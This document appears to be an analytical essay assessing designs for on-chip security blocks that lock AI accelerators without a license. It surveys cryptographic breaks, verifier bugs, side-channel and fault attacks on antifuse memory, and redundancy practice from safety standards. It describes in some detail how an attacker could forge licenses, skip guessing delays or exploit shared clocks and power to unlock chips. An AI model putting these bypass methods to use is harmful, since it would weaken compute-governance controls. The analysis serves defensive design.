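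The choice of curve makes little difference. Guang and colleagues use six symmetries that make secp256k1 easier to attack, but these and their other refinements together made the largest run only 1.29 to 1.38 times smaller than with an established method using the same addition circuit. For P-256, a curve common in internet security, *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) gives a higher figure of about 4,300 logical qubits, but its stricter assumptions about which qubits can interact probably explain much of the difference.

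Two curves do give some protection against other failures. Wenger and Hutter's binary and prime processors multiply, square and invert numbers in different ways, so a mistake in one may not be in the other. A mathematical shortcut could also exist for one type of curve but not the other.

### Chips that outlive their algorithm

No existing quantum computer comes close to running these attacks. *Quantum Horizon* says the largest machines have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that demonstrations have reached around 100 logical qubits or fewer. Forecasts vary. Long and colleagues cite one that puts the first attack on a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033.

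A chip that goes into service in 2028 could still be running in 2033 with the same public key in its circuits. An attacker doesn't need a fast quantum computer to break that key. Babbush and colleagues distinguish between stealing a Bitcoin payment in transit, which leaves the attacker only minutes, and attacking a public key that has been exposed for a long time, as a security block's key would be. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, calculate that a machine with about 26,000 atoms as qubits could break P-256 in around ten days, if it could complete each round of error correction in a millisecond. An attacker who broke the authorizer's key this way could then forge licenses on an ordinary computer for as long as the chips lasted.

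An ECDSA-only chip therefore relies on no opponent getting such a machine during the chip's lifetime. The covert billion-dollar project probably couldn't build one itself, but a nation state might, and might not announce it.

### Algorithms that fell without a quantum computer

Newer algorithms can fail much more suddenly. Rainbow, a 2005 signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, was one of NIST's three signature finalists when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in 2022. His attack recovered a private key for one of the smaller parameter sets in 53 hours on average. Later that year, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a 1997 theorem unrelated to cryptography to break SIKE, an encryption scheme that NIST had just selected for further study. The attack took about an hour on one processor core, although specialists had worked on the problem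 for 11 years.

Neither scheme became a standard, and lattice problems have had longer and wider scrutiny. But in April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for a family of lattice problems related to those behind ML-DSA. It would not have broken the standardized sizes directly, and other researchers found an error in it after eight days. A correct and practical attack of this kind could threaten both ML-DSA and FN-DSA, so using them together has much the same weakness as using two curves.

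AI's biggest visible effect so far has been on elliptic-curve attacks, where the contest's agents reduced the resources a known attack needs but didn't discover a new one. Researchers at Meta have trained neural networks to attack lattice problems since 2022, but the networks have succeeded only on versions with much simpler secrets than ML-DSA uses. AI could overcome both limits within the life of a chip.

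Hash-based signatures are the safest choice against a surprise of this sort, since they would fail only if the hash function did, and the other schemes depend on hash functions too. A chip with ECDSA, ML-DSA and hash-based blocks would make a forger solve three quite different problems. If the chip also had Petrie's symmetric-key blocks, some of its blocks would not depend on public-key cryptography at all.

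### A sound algorithm in a faulty verifier

Attackers don't have to break a signature algorithm if the circuit checks signatures incorrectly. In April 2022, Neil Madden of the software company ForgeRock revealed that Java versions 15 to 18 accepted an ECDSA signature in which r and s were both zero as valid for any message and any public key.

The ECDSA standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if r or s is zero before doing anything else, but Java's code left out this check. When s was zero, dividing by it should have been impossible, but the code used a shortcut that gave zero instead. Both multiples in the formula for R then became zero, so the result had a coordinate of zero, which matched r.

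If a security block had this flaw, anyone could open it without a quantum computer, a laboratory or any knowledge of the key. Like the rolled-over counter, the flaw would be in every layout and netlist made from the same RTL design.

A second ECDSA verifier by another author might well have stopped the attack, since developers introduced the flaw into Java when they rewrote older C++ code that rejected zeros. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution, though, because zero is the kind of input that several authors may forget to check. An ML-DSA verifier would be less likely to share the mistake because it doesn't divide by s.

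Careful testing can catch such errors earlier. Google had published a collection of difficult test signatures, Project Wycheproof, which includes this case. Formal verification goes further by proving that code matches a mathematical specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an ML-DSA program that an AI agent wrote and the researchers then formally verified. The agent followed the standard but also consulted an existing program for low-level choices, so the two programs are not fully independent. Ideally, each verifier on a chip would have a different author as well as a proof, because a proof can't reveal a rule that is missing from the specification.

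Two signature algorithms usually require two verifiers, which gives some protection against both a mathematical break and a coding mistake. Two verifiers for one algorithm do not protect against a forger who has the private key.

### Leaks from the authorizer's equipment

Some attacks on ECDSA endanger the authorizer but not the block. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on security chips from Infineon, including those in YubiKey login devices. When these chips signed a message, the time they took to divide by the secret number k depended on k. Roche measured their electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, worked out k, and used it to calculate the private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications.

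A block that verifies signatures also divides, but by s, which anyone can read in the license. It holds neither k nor the private key, so measuring it in the same way reveals nothing useful.

Petrie recommends that the authorizer keep its keys in certified hardware security modules, and suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys. EUCLEAK suggests that these parties should not all buy the same module, because one leak might then expose all their keys. An attacker would need physical access to the modules, which good guards can prevent, but an attacker who got the key could open every block that trusts it.

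Using a different algorithm doesn't remove the problem. ML-DSA can sign with or without fresh randomness in each signature, and *Zirah* (2026), a design for a signing device, notes that this choice matters for fault attacks. According to *WEPWAWET-CORE*, the randomness protects against fault attacks that exploit repeated values, but only if it is unpredictable.

### Requiring two signatures

A chip maker who wants to use both ECDSA and ML-DSA can split the blocks between them or make every block check both. If half the blocks use each algorithm, an attacker who breaks ECDSA can unlock half of them. If every block requires both signatures, the attacker must also break ML-DSA to unlock any block.

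Government agencies disagree about whether such combinations, called hybrids, are needed. Germany's BSI recommends using the new lattice schemes only together with an established algorithm. France's ANSSI has taken a similar position for the period until about 2030. Both agencies accept hash-based signatures on their own. The US National Security Agency says it has confidence in the new standards and does not require hybrids in national security systems. It points out that hybrids complicate products and that users would later have to make a second change to drop the old algorithm.

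The NSA's argument about a second change is weak here, because nobody can alter a finished block. Complexity is a fair concern. A block that requires two valid signatures stays locked if one verifier wrongly accepts a signature, but it shuts out a legitimate user if either verifier wrongly rejects a good license. An attacker could also aim a laser at the few gates that combine the two results.

Caliptra, an open hardware design from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a small security processor that sits inside a larger chip and checks that chip's firmware at startup. Version 2 already requires the firmware to carry two signatures, one using ECDSA on a 384-bit curve and the other using either ML-DSA or LMS, and loads the firmware only if both are valid.

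A chip needs only one Caliptra, so Caliptra's circuits can be large. In a security block, an ECDSA verifier of about 16,000 gate equivalents and a hash-based verifier of about 10,000 would together have 104,000 transistors. Putting both verifiers in each of 10,000 blocks would take up 1.3% of an H100's transistors, compared with 0.65% if half the blocks had only the ECDSA verifier and the other half had only the hash-based one.

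## Blocks that do without randomness, public keys or cryptography

If all of a chip's blocks check signatures, even of different kinds, the chip still relies on random number generators that never repeat and on signatures that nobody can forge. Petrie's three additional designs do without random numbers, public-key cryptography or any cryptography, but each depends on something the main block doesn't need.

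All three blocks store data in antifuses, which are memory cells with a thin insulating layer. A high-voltage pulse permanently breaks down this layer, turning a 0 into a 1, and the cell keeps its value without power. Nobody is known to have built any of these blocks, so the evidence comes from small cipher circuits and attacks on other chips.

### A counter instead of random numbers

The main block's nonces only have to be different every time, but Petrie notes that it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound. Suppose a generator's output looks random but restarts the same sequence whenever the chip powers on. Statistical tests on a running chip would not detect this, and the owner could save the first license and reuse it after every restart.

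A generator can also be partly predictable. If a disturbance leaves only 20 of the nonce's 128 bits random, there are about a million possible nonces. An owner who received two licenses a day and saved them all for five years would have 3,650, enough to match about one in 290 of the possible nonces. If each restart produces a new nonce and takes a minute, the owner would need about five hours to find a match. Petrie suggests combining several generators with XOR, which keeps the result unpredictable as long as one of them works and they are independent, but a disturbance that affects them all would defeat this protection.

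The counter block builds its nonce from its identifier and the number of licenses it has used. Antifuses can't hold an ordinary binary counter, whose bits flip back and forth, so the block writes one more bit for each license. Daily licenses for five years take 1,826 bits, and Petrie allows 2,000. The other 174 have to cover restarts, since a block needs a new license whenever the chip powers on.

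Chips printed from the same masks start out identical, so the manufacturer has to write the identifiers afterwards. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each need ten billion identifiers, which fit in 34 bits. The identifiers don't have to be secret, but two blocks with the same identifier and count would accept the same license. Anyone can also predict a block's future nonces and request licenses in advance. To prevent stockpiling, the authorizer would have to keep its own count for each block and sign only the next number.

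The counter block's main new assumption is that its count actually increases. Writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from a source outside the block, which several blocks might share. Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable this source. If the block then adds to its allowance without checking that the new bit was written, the same license will work repeatedly.

An unchecked counter has made ordinary computers easier to attack. Windows counts failed PIN attempts to limit how fast a thief can guess. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* (2026) describes how researchers at the Technical University of Berlin reset this count by restoring an older copy. A second counter, in a separate memory chip, should have exposed the old copy, but AMD's security processor never checked that this counter had gone up. The worst-case time for guessing a six-digit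 PIN fell from about 19 years to 20 days.

A security block can avoid this mistake because it contains its own antifuses, so it can write the bit, read it back and only then add to the allowance. If the voltage source fails, the block adds nothing to the allowance, which inconveniences a legitimate owner but doesn't help a thief.

### A secret key instead of a public key

The second design uses AES-256, the version of the AES cipher with a 256-bit key. Each block stores its own key in antifuses, and the authorizer keeps a copy. The block sends out a random nonce, and the authorizer encrypts it and returns the result as the license. The block also encrypts the nonce and compares the two results. Someone without the key would have one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing the right answer.

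Shor's algorithm is no threat here because there is no public key to attack. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching for a key, would reduce the search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible.

In exchange, the designer has to keep secrets safe in several places. Separate keys limit what a thief gains by extracting one, but the authorizer has to store them all, and anyone who copies that list can unlock every block. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the list would take up about 320 gigabytes. The authorizer could calculate the keys from a single master key, but the master key would then be as valuable as the list. The facility that writes the keys into the chips could also copy them, which matters if the opponent is a nation state that helped make the chips.

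An attacker may also recover a key by measuring the block's power use. The usual defense is masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts so that no single part reveals anything about it. Masking makes the circuit bigger. *Securing an Efficient Lightweight AES Accelerator* (Huang, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2023) reports an area of 139,415 square micrometers for its smallest unprotected circuit, on an old 180 nm process, and 2.6 times that for the masked version. Masking also needs a steady supply of random numbers, so the AES block depends on its random number generator for more than the nonce.

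Tests of masking have had mixed results. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues masked a very small AES circuit in 2011 and found that some sophisticated attacks still worked. Raspberry Pi has offered $20,000 to anyone who can extract the key from a protected AES program on its RP2350 microcontroller, a small, cheap processor for simple devices. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had succeeded after almost six months. The company then made the task easier by turning off one defense, the shuffling of the order of operations, and extended the deadline to October 31, 2026. The lack of a winner is only weak evidence of security, since a $20,000 prize attracts far less effort than a billion-dollar project could buy.

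### Checking the 20 square micrometers

Petrie writes that an AES circuit with side-channel protection takes up 20 µm² on a 40 nm process, citing *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). The paper's main claim is that its design needs at least 55% less area than the best earlier design of its kind.

The figure of 20 µm² cannot be right for a whole AES circuit. A simple NAND gate takes up roughly 0.7 to 0.9 µm² on such a process, so only about two dozen would fit. Lan, of Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, presented a 40 nm AES chip designed to be as small as possible. It occupies 1,800 µm², 90 times as much, and its 269 flip-flops alone would not fit into 20 µm².

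The error only slightly weakens Petrie's conclusion that tens of thousands of AES blocks would use less than 1% of a modern accelerator. The unprotected circuit by Moradi and colleagues has 2,400 gate equivalents. Masking might increase that to about 6,200, and the longer key of AES-256 might increase it further, to perhaps 8,000. At four transistors per gate equivalent, 10,000 such circuits would have 320 million transistors, or 0.4% of the number in an H100. About 25,000 would fit into 1%, not counting the antifuses and random number generators.

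### Fifty bits at a time from a stored secret

The third design does not rely on mathematics that someone could break. The manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into each block's antifuses and gives the authorizer a copy. To request a license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the authorizer answers with the bits at those positions.

Each license reveals part of the secret to anyone who records it, so Petrie makes these licenses last a month and allows for about 100 over five years, 60 for monthly renewals and 40 for restarts. Together they reveal at most 5,000 bits. From this, Petrie concludes that an attacker would know 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. That would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year if the block forces a one-second delay per attempt.

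The number of unknown bits varies from one request to the next, though, and the attacker benefits from the easy ones. Let r be the share of the secret that is still unrevealed. Each requested bit is known with probability 1 − r, and the attacker guesses an unknown bit correctly half the time, so the chance of getting one bit right is 1 − r/2. The chance of getting all 50 right is

P(success) = (1 − r/2)⁵⁰

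When half the secret is out, this is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one attempt per second, the attacker needs 20 days on average instead of a year. About one request in 300 asks for 15 unknown bits or fewer, and on those a guess is at least a thousand times as likely to succeed as Petrie's calculation assumes. (A block that delays both the request and the check by a second could up to double these times.)

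Random requests would overlap, though, so 100 of them would usually leave about 61% of the secret unrevealed, making the average time about two years. But an owner planning to break free of the authorizer can reduce the overlap by drawing many requests and submitting only the one that reveals the most. Even with half the secret already revealed, an owner who drew one request per second for a month would usually find one that would reveal 42 or more new bits. The 20-day figure is therefore safer to design for.

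Each license lasts only a month, so the attacker has to keep guessing. If a successful guess took 20 days on average, the attacker would gain allowance faster than the block uses it, and the block could run permanently. If it took two years, the block would run about 4% of the time. Guessing takes almost no effort, and an attacker can do it on every block of every chip at once, so additional copies of the block would add little protection.

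A larger secret solves the problem. The times below are averages after 100 licenses, at one guess per second.

| Secret (bits) | Bits per license | No overlap between requests | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 20 days | 2.2 years |
| 10,000 | 100 | No guessing needed | 19 years |
| 20,000 | 50 | 510 years | 1,600 years |
| 20,000 | 100 | 99,000 years | 150 million years |

Asking for 100 bits per license without enlarging the secret would backfire, because 100 licenses could then reveal the whole secret. With a 10,000-bit secret and no overlap, 46 bits per license is the best choice, but it gains only about two days over Petrie's 50. The authorizer also has to stop after 100 licenses, or an owner could collect the rest of the secret by claiming to need frequent restarts.

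The delay is just as important as the secret. At a thousand guesses per second, 20 days of guessing would take only half an hour. The Berlin researchers defeated a limit on guessing rather than the PIN itself, and an attacker might try the same here. The block should at least impose the delay again after every restart, so that nobody can skip it by switching the power off and on.

A counter would make this design much stronger, although Petrie doesn't propose one. If the block used its secret in order, 50 bits for the first license and the next 50 for the second, no request would include a bit that an earlier license had revealed. A secret of 5,000 bits would last for 100 licenses, and guessing a license would take 18 million years on average. This version wouldn't need a random number generator, but it would need a counter that an attacker can't stop from advancing.

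### How attackers read the RP2350's antifuses

Raspberry Pi's first contest for the RP2350 offered a prize for reading a secret from the chip's antifuse memory. In *Security through transparency* (January 2025), the company announced four successful entries and an attack by Hextree, a security firm it had hired. All five attacks required physical access to the chip. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later presented a joint account of the work, also titled *Security through Transparency*, at a security conference.

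Most of the attackers read the secret with ordinary commands, without touching the memory cells. They first used voltage drops, laser light or electromagnetic pulses to make the chip run unsigned code or drop its access restrictions. *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (Hackaday, 2026) reports that the Ledger Donjon team used a laser to turn the debugging functions back on. A security block has no software or debugging functions, and it never has to output its secret. Most of these attacks would therefore fail against it, as long as its designers also keep the secret out of reach of the circuits that factories use to test chips.

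Aedan Cullen's entry matters more for the counter block. It interrupted the power supply of the antifuse memory, which then kept returning the last value it had read. The chip was supposed to detect such interruptions by reading a known value, but the memory happened to be repeating that same value. A false reading like this might cause a counter block to record a bit as written when it wasn't. The block could guard against this by checking that the new cell reads 1 and the next cell still reads 0, because a memory that only repeats one value would fail that check.

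The security firm IOActive attacked the cells directly, imaging them with an ion beam and a method that chip makers use to find defects. The cells appear in pairs that share a contact. IOActive could tell whether a pair contained a 1 but not which cell held it, so Raspberry Pi says the firm has "(almost)" demonstrated that the stored bits can be extracted.

This partial reading would affect the two designs with stored secrets very differently. A 256-bit AES key fills 128 pairs. On average, 32 of them contain no 1, which reveals 64 bits, and the other 96 have three possibilities each. That leaves about 2¹⁵² possible keys, far too many to search. With the 10,000-bit secret, the attacker's chance of guessing an unrevealed bit correctly would rise from one half to three quarters. Guessing a license would then take 20 days on average for a brand-new block, and 13 minutes at most once licenses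 had revealed half the secret.

Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as 01 or 10, which doubles the number of cells but makes all pairs look the same. An attacker using IOActive's method might still separate the two cells of a pair by editing the circuit, with extra work for each bit. To guard against that, Raspberry Pi recommends storing a much larger secret and hashing it to get the key, so that an attacker has to read all of it correctly. An AES block could do this if it had a hash circuit, but the third design couldn't, because it has to compare individual bits of the secret with the license.

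Reading the cells might not help a chip thief. If a laboratory has to strip away the chip's wiring to see them, it destroys the only chip that the secrets could unlock. A thief needs a method that leaves the chip working and, on the covert project's budget, costs no more than $100,000 per chip. Power measurements and fault injection are more likely than imaging to meet these conditions. IOActive hadn't tried its method on other antifuse memories or manufacturing processes, but expected it to work widely.

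The contest also casts doubt on glitch detectors and random delays, two defenses that Petrie recommends for all blocks. Even at their highest sensitivity, the RP2350's detectors missed enough voltage disturbances to make attacks feasible, and Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal the chip's random delays. Raspberry Pi now thinks attackers can time several faults more reliably than it had assumed.

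### Physical unclonable functions

Petrie works out only the antifuse version of the third design, but mentions that the secret could instead come from physical unclonable functions, whose responses differ from chip to chip. The manufacturer would measure these responses in a trusted facility and give them to the authorizer. Because the chip would produce the secret bits only when they are needed, an attacker who images the unpowered chip may find nothing to read.

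The responses can vary with temperature and age. The block could tolerate a few wrong bits, but this also helps an attacker. Guessing 50 unknown bits takes an average of 36 million years at one random guess per second. If the block accepts up to five errors, the average drops to 15 years, even for a block that has never received a license.

*Ultra-low Energy Circuit Building Blocks for Security Technologies*, by Mathew, Satpathy and colleagues at Intel, describes a hybrid design that deals with the noise in the circuit itself and produces a completely stable key. It also describes a random number generator and an AES circuit of 2,040 gates. Together, these are most of the parts of an AES block without antifuses.

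The third design needs thousands of bits, whereas a key needs only a few hundred. Some unclonable functions can answer a huge number of requests with little hardware, but a much smaller number of physical differences determines their answers. Researchers have trained machine-learning models to predict the answers of several such designs from a sample, and an owner who saves the licenses collects such a sample. A large array of independent cells avoids this problem but takes up space, as antifuses do.

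A physically unclonable function (PUF) can also be built from the same kind of breakdown as an antifuse. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) describes cells whose values depend partly on "soft" breakdown, after which the insulating layer looks almost untouched under an electron microscope. The paper argues that this makes the cells harder to read than antifuses but concedes that a very resourceful attacker could do it. This assessment predates IOActive's result by several years.

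### Which failure defeats which design

The table compares the main block with the three additional designs, as Petrie describes them. "Opens" means the failure alone would let an attacker unlock blocks of that design.

| Failure | Main block | Counter block | AES block | Stored-secret block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number generators repeat their output | Opens | Holds | Opens | Opens |
| Attacker forges ECDSA signatures or steals the signing key | Opens | Opens | Holds | Holds |
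| License count stops going up | Holds | Opens | Holds | Holds |
| Attacker breaks AES | Holds | Holds | Opens | Holds |
| Attacker reads antifuses without ruining the chip | Holds | Holds | Opens | Opens |
| Authorizer's list of secrets leaks | Holds | Holds | Opens | Opens |
| Attacker bypasses the delay between guesses | Holds | Holds | Holds | Opens |
| All designs reuse faulty code for the usage allowance | Opens | Opens | Opens | Opens |

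Apart from the shared code, the random number generator is the most dangerous item in the table. If the chip had equal numbers of each design, repeated random numbers would let an attacker open three quarters of its blocks, which is enough if the attacker needs only a majority. Using a counter instead of random numbers in the stored-secret block would reduce this to half. But two designs would then rely on counters instead of one, so a failure of the counters would also open half the blocks. An AES block could use a counter for its nonces too, but its masking would still need random numbers.

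## Placing the variants and finding what they still share

Using several designs protects a chip only if an attacker who breaks one of them still can't make much use of the chip. Petrie leaves open whether an attacker has to defeat every security block or only a majority. In the earlier example of three designs that share a weakness, the risk is 2.2% if the attacker has to defeat every block and 6.6% if a majority is enough.

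Petrie expects the number to be high because a fault in any part of an AI chip would spoil the whole computation, but that is true only while the chip keeps sending work to the faulty part. Nvidia's H100 design has 144 processing units, but the version for large servers ships with only 132 enabled, so Nvidia can sell chips with a few defective units.

Suppose each of five designs guards a fifth of the 132 units. An attacker who breaks one design gets about 26 working units per chip. If the chip can steer work away from the locked units, 10,000 stolen chips have as many usable units as 2,000 fully unlocked ones. The stolen chips might do more than a fifth of their normal work, because the speed of running an AI model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the 26 units could use all of the chip's memory bandwidth.

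### Several guards on each path

Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks guard every data path, but doesn't say that these blocks should have different designs.

Suppose a chip has n designs in equal shares, and k blocks of different designs guard each path in series, so that data gets through only if all k are open. If every combination of k designs guards the same number of paths, breaking b designs opens this share of them:

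Share opened = C(b, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so five designs, A to E, can form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs. If a pair of designs guards each path, breaking A alone opens none of them. Breaking both A and B opens only the paths guarded by that pair, a tenth of the total.

The table gives the results for five designs. The last column covers the opposite failure, in which one design wrongly rejects valid licenses and stops every path it guards. The share of paths lost is then k/n.

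| Guards per path | One design broken | Two broken | Three broken | Four broken | Paths stopped if one design rejects valid licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

More guards therefore make the chip harder to unlock but easier to stop by accident. Two guards per path also take twice as many blocks, unless each block guards more paths.

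Guards in series also cause some delay. Each guard checks signatures in the background without holding up the data, but the data must pass through at least one gate in each guard. To use made-up times, if a clock cycle lasts 0.60 nanoseconds, a signal needs 0.55, and each guard adds 0.02, then two guards fit and three do not. The designer could give the third guard its own pipeline stage, which delays each piece of data by a full cycle but lets the same amount through per second. Petrie's advice to put blocks where timing is least tight becomes harder to follow when every path needs two or three such places.

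### Mixing designs within a processing unit

A designer can avoid most of this delay by giving the designs different jobs. In each processing unit, one design could control addition, another reading from memory, and a third sending results. No path would have more than one security block, but the unit would work only if all three designs were open.

The formula then applies to whole units instead of paths. If each unit on the 132-unit chip depends on two of the five designs, breaking one design gives an attacker no working units, and breaking two gives about 13. If each unit depends on all five, the attacker has to break all five, but a single design that wrongly rejects licenses would shut down the whole chip.

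This works only if a unit needs every guarded job. An AI accelerator often has more than one circuit that can add, so an attacker might rewrite a program to use an unguarded one. Petrie calls this class of attack "execution bypass", and the layout audit is meant to prevent it.

Mixing the designs also puts them close together, so one local disturbance could reach them all. In the simulations by Sheikh and colleagues, replication didn't help when a disturbance covered part of every replica. But to unlock a chip this way, an attacker would have to repeat the disturbance all over it, whereas a forged license works everywhere at once. Mixing is therefore better against attacks in bulk. If two blocks guard the same path, the designer can still keep them apart by putting one where the data leaves the memory and the other where it enters the processing unit.

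### Parts that different variants share

Two variants with different algorithms and authors can still fail together if they depend on the same wire, tool or person. A shared part is most dangerous if its failure makes the blocks allow unauthorized use. If its failure only locks the chip, the legitimate owner can't use it, but a thief gains nothing.

| Shared part | Could its failure open blocks? | How to separate it |
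|---|---|---|
| Clock | Yes, if it ticks too early | Separate clock wiring for each variant |
| Reset | Yes, if counters miss it at power-on; an extra reset only stops them | Separate reset lines, and counters that reject random starting values |
| Power supply | Yes, through a brief voltage drop; a lasting failure stops the chip | Separate supply wiring and voltage monitors |
| High-voltage source for antifuses | Only in counter blocks that don't check what they have written | Several sources |
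| License delivery | No, the blocks stop when their allowances run out | A second delivery circuit |
| Connection to the essential logic | Yes, whichever variant is behind it | A different job and different gates for each variant |
| Cell library | Yes, if the same weak cell fails in every variant | Different libraries, at least for critical registers |
| Design software | Yes, if it adds the same error or backdoor to every variant | Tools from different vendors |
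| Factory | Yes, through a backdoor | Some blocks on a chip from another factory |
| Authorizer | Yes, if someone steals or misuses its keys; losing the keys stops the blocks | A different keyholder for each variant |
| Specification | Yes, if it leaves out a necessary check | Separately written specifications and independent review |

The connection to the essential logic matters most, because it comes after all the checks. In the left-or-right switch, a single wire indicates whether any allowance remains. If every variant ended in a wire like this, an attacker could use the same kind of circuit edit on all of them and ignore the cryptography. A designer who combines two blocks' decisions in one gate to save time creates the same weakness.

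If a security block had its own clock, an attacker could stop that clock while some allowance was left. The block would then never count down to zero, and the essential logic would keep running on its separate clock. A block should therefore use the same clock as the logic it controls, so that stopping it stops both. Different variants can use different branches of the chip's clock wiring, but a disturbance at the source would still reach every branch.

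A missed reset is dangerous because memory cells can hold arbitrary values when the power comes on. Petrie's allowance is supposed to start at zero, but a counter that misses the reset might start in the billions. The block could store check bits with the count and treat any mismatch as zero.

The antifuse voltage source matters mainly to the counter block, because the other two antifuse designs do nothing but read their cells once they have left the factory. The circuit that raises the voltage is called a charge pump, and if several counter blocks share one, its failure would probably affect them all at once.

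A failure in license delivery can't open a correctly designed block, but it can stop every variant on the chip. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days, so the owner has time to restore a broken connection, and planning backup channels such as satellite links or physically transported storage devices.

All the circuits on one piece of silicon come from the same factory. Petrie suggests hiding some blocks in the logic layer of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips next to the processor, because that layer is hard to reach. If a different company made the layer, this would also split the blocks between factories. For the main chip, Petrie relies on taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for backdoors.

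The arrangement of the blocks could have a political use if each design had a separate authorizer. If two countries each held the keys to a different design, and both designs guarded every path, the chip would run only while both countries approved, so either could shut it down alone.

A common specification is the hardest shared element to avoid, because the variants have to do the same job. If the specification leaves out the case of zero allowance, the counter may roll over in every variant.

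### Redundant circuits in safety standards

Safety engineers have used duplicate circuits for decades, and must ensure that a failure in one doesn't affect the other. They needed new rules when manufacturers wanted to put both circuits on one chip. IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Both call a common-mode failure a "common cause failure".

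IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012) describes how the rules for such chips came about. IFA, a German institute for occupational safety, supported a proposal based on the work of a group of experts, who had tried out their measures on real industrial devices. In 2010, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) included the proposal as Annex E in part 2 of its standard IEC 61508. The annex is normative, so chips must follow it if their makers claim compliance for on-chip redundancy.

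The annex requires the redundant circuits to be strictly physically separated, a minimum distance apart, and protected against power supply faults, for example by giving each circuit its own supply. The connections between the circuits must not cross. Each circuit also needs self-tests that catch at least 60% of its failures and respond to heat from defects in the chip. Even so, safety engineers do not put redundant circuits on the same chip when the risks are particularly high.

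The annex also limits β, the share of failures that hit both copies. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018), β must be below 25%, which is high compared with the 1%, 5% or 10% found elsewhere in the standard. Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, disputes the fixed limit and argues that the permissible β depends on how often the chip fails and how many of the shared failures it detects.

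The numbers explain the argument. At SIL 3, the second-highest of the standard's four safety levels, a system may have up to 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. If a chip fails 400 times per billion hours and a quarter of the failures hit both copies undetected, there are exactly 100 shared failures. A chip that fails only 200 times could have a β of 50% and still meet the limit. (This leaves out failures in other parts of the system.)

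Annex E covers identical copies and, as Analog Devices points out, offers no guidance on digital circuits with different designs. A chip maker could use the annex's rules to keep security blocks apart, but not to calculate how much a second variant would help.

ISO 26262 uses the term "dependent failures" for both common cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. The trade magazine Power Systems Design says that designers of car and industrial motor controls have to account for both kinds. In a chip with security blocks, a defective counter block might draw so much current from a shared charge pump that neighboring blocks can't write their antifuses.

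A faulty clock or power supply can make identical copies produce the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would miss the error. *SafeLS* (2023), which describes a processor for safety-critical systems, explains that engineers usually make redundant copies differ so that a shared fault causes different errors in each. According to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), functions at ASIL D, the highest safety level for cars, require such diversity.

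### Paired processor cores

Designers usually provide this diversity through lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results. Texas Instruments' *Safety Manual for TMS570LS04x, TMS570LS03x, and TMS570LS02x* (2014) describes how one family of microcontrollers does this. The two cores are at least 100 micrometers apart, and one is flipped and rotated. Each core has its own branch of the clock wiring and its own power ring, the wiring that distributes power around the core.

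The second core also runs two clock cycles behind the first, so a sudden voltage drop hits the cores at different steps of the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. The chip holds back the first core's results for two cycles so that it can compare results from the same step. Texas Instruments uses the same delay in another chip specifically to deal with failures of shared parts such as the clock and power supply.

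These cores differ much less than most of Petrie's variants would. A flipped and rotated core is still a copy, so the arrangement helps against physical faults but not against a mistake in the RTL design.

Lockstep also relies on a comparison, which Petrie's blocks don't have. The closest equivalent would be a block that requires two valid signatures.

### The flight computers of the Boeing 777

Pilots of the Boeing 777 steer mainly through electronics, so Boeing had to ensure that one fault could not disable the controls. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, says that Boeing used triple redundancy for computing, electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. According to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, two dedicated generators on each engine power the flight-control system, which can also run on the airplane's main supply. The airplane has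 three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes that use different types of microprocessor.

In *Boeing B-777*, Bartley (2001) nevertheless calls all nine lanes "identical". Bartley, who worked at Boeing, may mean that they do the same calculations, since the chapter is about how the lanes check each other.

Within a computer, two lanes can mark the third as faulty if its results differ from theirs. The three computers then compare their commands and use the middle value. If they calculate rudder angles of 4, 5 and 30 degrees, for example, the airplane uses 5. Airlines can fly passengers for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of order, as long as the two lanes are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out of order.

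Boeing put a different type of processor in each lane of a flight computer, so a flaw in one type would affect only one lane per computer, and the other two could outvote it. If each computer had used only one type, the same flaw would have disabled an entire computer. Mixing several designs of security block within each processing unit would be similar, except that the goal would be to keep the blocks locked rather than to keep a computer working.

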